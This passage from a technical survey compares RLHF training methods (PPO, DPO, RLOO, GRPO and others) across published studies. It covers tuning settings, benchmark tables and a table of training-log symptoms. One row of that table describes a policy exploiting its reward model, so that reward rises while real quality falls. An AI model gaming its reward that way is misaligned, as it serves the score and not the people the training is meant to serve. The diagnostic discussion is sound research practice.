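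### The sixteen-token answers

PPO lost by its widest margin in Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison on HH with Llama, where its answers averaged 16.5 tokens and DPO's averaged 104. PPO's answers on HH also became very short in Baheti and colleagues' study.

Short answers can result from a reward model that scores them highly or from an optimiser that fails. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, optimiser failure is the more likely cause. PPO's reward on test prompts stayed below that of the vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE and RLOO, so PPO was failing to maximise the reward it was trained on.

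Clipping rarely took effect in these runs, so the vanilla policy gradient is in practice PPO with $\lambda=1$. It is a far stronger baseline than the one the paper labels PPO. RLOO leads it by 12 points, compared with 32 points over the labelled PPO baseline.

Unequal tuning of the learning rate probably mattered less. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, but RLOO's extra rate was the highest of the three, and all the final runs used the lowest, 10⁻⁶.

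Differences in answer length can also distort diversity scores. In their results, PPO scored highest, with 0.34 for single words against 0.10 for RLOO, probably because a 16-token answer has little room for repetition. Cutting all answers to the same length before measuring diversity would avoid this problem.

### PPO with tuned settings

Two other studies from 2024 took more trouble over PPO, and in both it beat DPO. Their settings have surprisingly little in common.

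| Setting | Xu and colleagues, HH dialogues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Tülu 2, 13 billion parameters |
| $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.95 |
| Completions per batch | 512 | 64 |
| Batch split into | 4 updates | 1 update |
| Policy learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.05 (0.0325 with the larger reward model) |
| Passes over the prompts | 5, keeping the best checkpoint | 1 |
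| Reference model | Slowly follows the policy | Frozen |
| Advantages | Normalised | Normalised |

On HH, Xu and colleagues' PPO model scored 0.718 on the independent reward model, compared with 0.611 for their DPO model and 0.678 for a DPO model trained on fresh pairs. When GPT-4 judged PPO against ordinary DPO on 100 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, PPO won 42 and DPO won 30. That lead is only 1.4 standard errors, but human judges also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%. These comparisons don't control for KL divergence, because the study compared each method's selected checkpoint.

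The study is best known for crediting PPO's success to three techniques: normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Xu and colleagues added them one after another to a baseline with a batch size of 64.

| Version of PPO | HH, independent reward | Introductory programming problems solved within five attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 |
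| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4 |

For programming, PPO ruins the model without these techniques and improves it with them. For dialogue, the baseline without them already achieved 94% of the final gain, so they don't explain why PPO worked on HH here but failed on it in Ahmadian and colleagues' test. The choice of $\lambda=1$ is a better candidate, since it removes the critic's bias from the average update.

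It cannot be the whole explanation, however. Ivison and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$ and initialised the critic from the reward model, the combination that Yuan and colleagues later blamed for shrinking outputs in long reasoning. Ivison's PPO models showed no sign of such a collapse, and were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. The missing experiment is to rerun PPO on HH with the first Llama model, changing $\lambda$ and the critic's initialisation separately.

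Ivison and colleagues also made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The PPO that beat DPO in their study was essentially a policy gradient method with a critic. Their printed loss has the reference model in the denominator of the ratio, where the sampling model should be. They trained on five preference datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks in six categories, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

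| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO leads every time, by 0.7 points on average, and a paired test on these five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. The choice of data matters far more, with 6.3 points between the best and worst datasets under DPO. The category averages also hide a good deal. PPO gained 2.9 points in coding and lost 2.5 in truthfulness. Its gain of 2.3 in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO damaged the model's safety more than PPO did. (In one passage the paper describes DPO as the better method for Llama 3, but its own results have PPO ahead, at 64.9 to 64.1.)

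*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) successfully reproduced OpenAI's earlier RLHF work on the short summaries of TL;DR. It also documented how PPO's results scale with the size of Pythia models, the family Ahmadian and colleagues used. PPO's failures on HH are therefore not typical of its results on short texts.

### A fair baseline for DPO

The same scrutiny should apply when PPO wins. On CodeContest, a set of competition programming problems, Xu and colleagues report that PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero. Within one pass over the data, the DPO model had begun to write meaningless code. This is as complete a failure as a PPO model that answers in 16 tokens, and tuning could again be the reason. Xu and colleagues tuned DPO's batch size but kept its learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and $\beta$ at 0.1. Ivison and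 colleagues searched over both and chose half that learning rate and a tenth of that $\beta$, though for a different model and different tasks.

DPO's results also depend on the starting model and the training data. In a test on safety data, Xu and colleagues started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Supervised training on safe answers from the dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. With four rounds of freshly sampled pairs, DPO reached 99.9%, so its poor safety was largely due to the data. Even then, its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

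PPO did slightly worse than the supervised model at all three difficulty levels of the APPS programming problems when applied to the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. It produced gains only at 13 and 34 billion parameters.

### A comparison of eighteen algorithms

PPO again did poorly in the widest comparison. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 algorithms (17 according to the abstract) in more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every algorithm got the same tuning budget, a grid of three settings with three values each. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the trained models' answers with those of the supervised model on 200 prompts. The win rates for some of the algorithms, in per cent, were as follows.

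| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| Online DPO | 69 | 69 |
| Online IPO or its stored-pair equivalent | 69 | 51 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| Actor-critic | 56 | 59 |

PPO trails REINFORCE with a baseline by 10 or 11 points, a little over two standard errors on each task. Spangher and colleagues attribute this to PPO's heavy regularisation and its limit on each update. Their results suggest that the cause is instead the critic, which PPO shares with plain actor-critic training. Plain actor-critic training lacks PPO's clipping, yet it did no better than PPO.

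For PPO, the grid covered the learning rate, the weight of the KL term and the sampling temperature, but not $\lambda$ or anything to do with how the critic learns, so the search could not have fixed a bad critic. Every method got the same number of trials, which favoured methods with fewer settings to tune. For PPO and many other methods, the best learning rate was often 10⁻⁷, the lowest in the grid, so even lower values may work better.

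The ranking has other weaknesses. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. Random errors at that rate would make real differences look smaller by pulling all win rates towards 50%, while a shared bias could favour one style of answer. The paper names IPO among the consistently best algorithms, although it barely beat the supervised model on HH. Some runs with high rewards had also collapsed, and one "summary" was a single word fragment repeated dozens of times. The results are useful to someone who wants a method that works with little tuning on a small model, but they don't establish how good PPO can be.

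The 2026 comparisons of SAO with GRPO and of BPCO with Dr. GRPO, described earlier, are closer to a fair test, but they mainly used mathematics and code tasks. For the same reason, SAO's use in training GLM-5.2 provides little evidence about which optimiser suits short preference answers.

### Symptoms in the training logs

Many bad baselines show symptoms before anyone compares final scores. The most common symptoms have more than one possible cause, and a quick check can often distinguish between the causes.

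| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while judged quality falls | The policy exploits the reward model; $\beta$ is too low; training has run too long | Read the highest-scoring answers, and have an independent judge compare earlier checkpoints |
| Answers become very short | Critic bias at $\lambda<1$; a KL penalty that makes every extra token costly; a reward model that prefers short texts | Repeat a short run with $\lambda=1$, then with a lower $\beta$; compare rewards for short and long answers to the same prompt |
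| Answers keep growing | A reward model or judge that prefers long texts | Plot reward against length within each prompt, and use a length-corrected win rate |
| KL divergence jumps | Learning rate too high; too many updates per batch; generation and training software that disagree | Compare the two programs' token probabilities before the first update, then halve the learning rate |
| The critic predicts impossible rewards | An unbounded output layer; a critic that has not caught up with the policy | Compare predictions with the actual final rewards at several positions in the text |
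| Advantages within a group vanish | Prompts that are too easy or too hard; answers that have become nearly identical | Count groups that are all right, all wrong or nearly identical in wording |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide the last symptom when a reward model supplies the scores, so the log should also include the spread of the raw rewards.

PPO training can fail after a seemingly harmless change if the critic lags behind. Ivison and colleagues found that generating text took up more than 95% of PPO's training time, so they tried sampling 512 completions at once instead of 64 and dividing them into eight updates. Training became severely unstable. They had computed the token probabilities and critic predictions once for the whole batch, so both were out of date by the later updates, and the critic's loss was not falling fast enough for its predictions to be reliable.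 Recomputing the probabilities and predictions before each update restored stability.

The larger batches then cut the training time from 60 hours to 12, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. These are single runs, so the exact loss is uncertain. Still, the drop is almost as large as PPO's average lead over DPO in the same study, so choosing a batch size to save time could have changed the paper's conclusion about the two algorithms.
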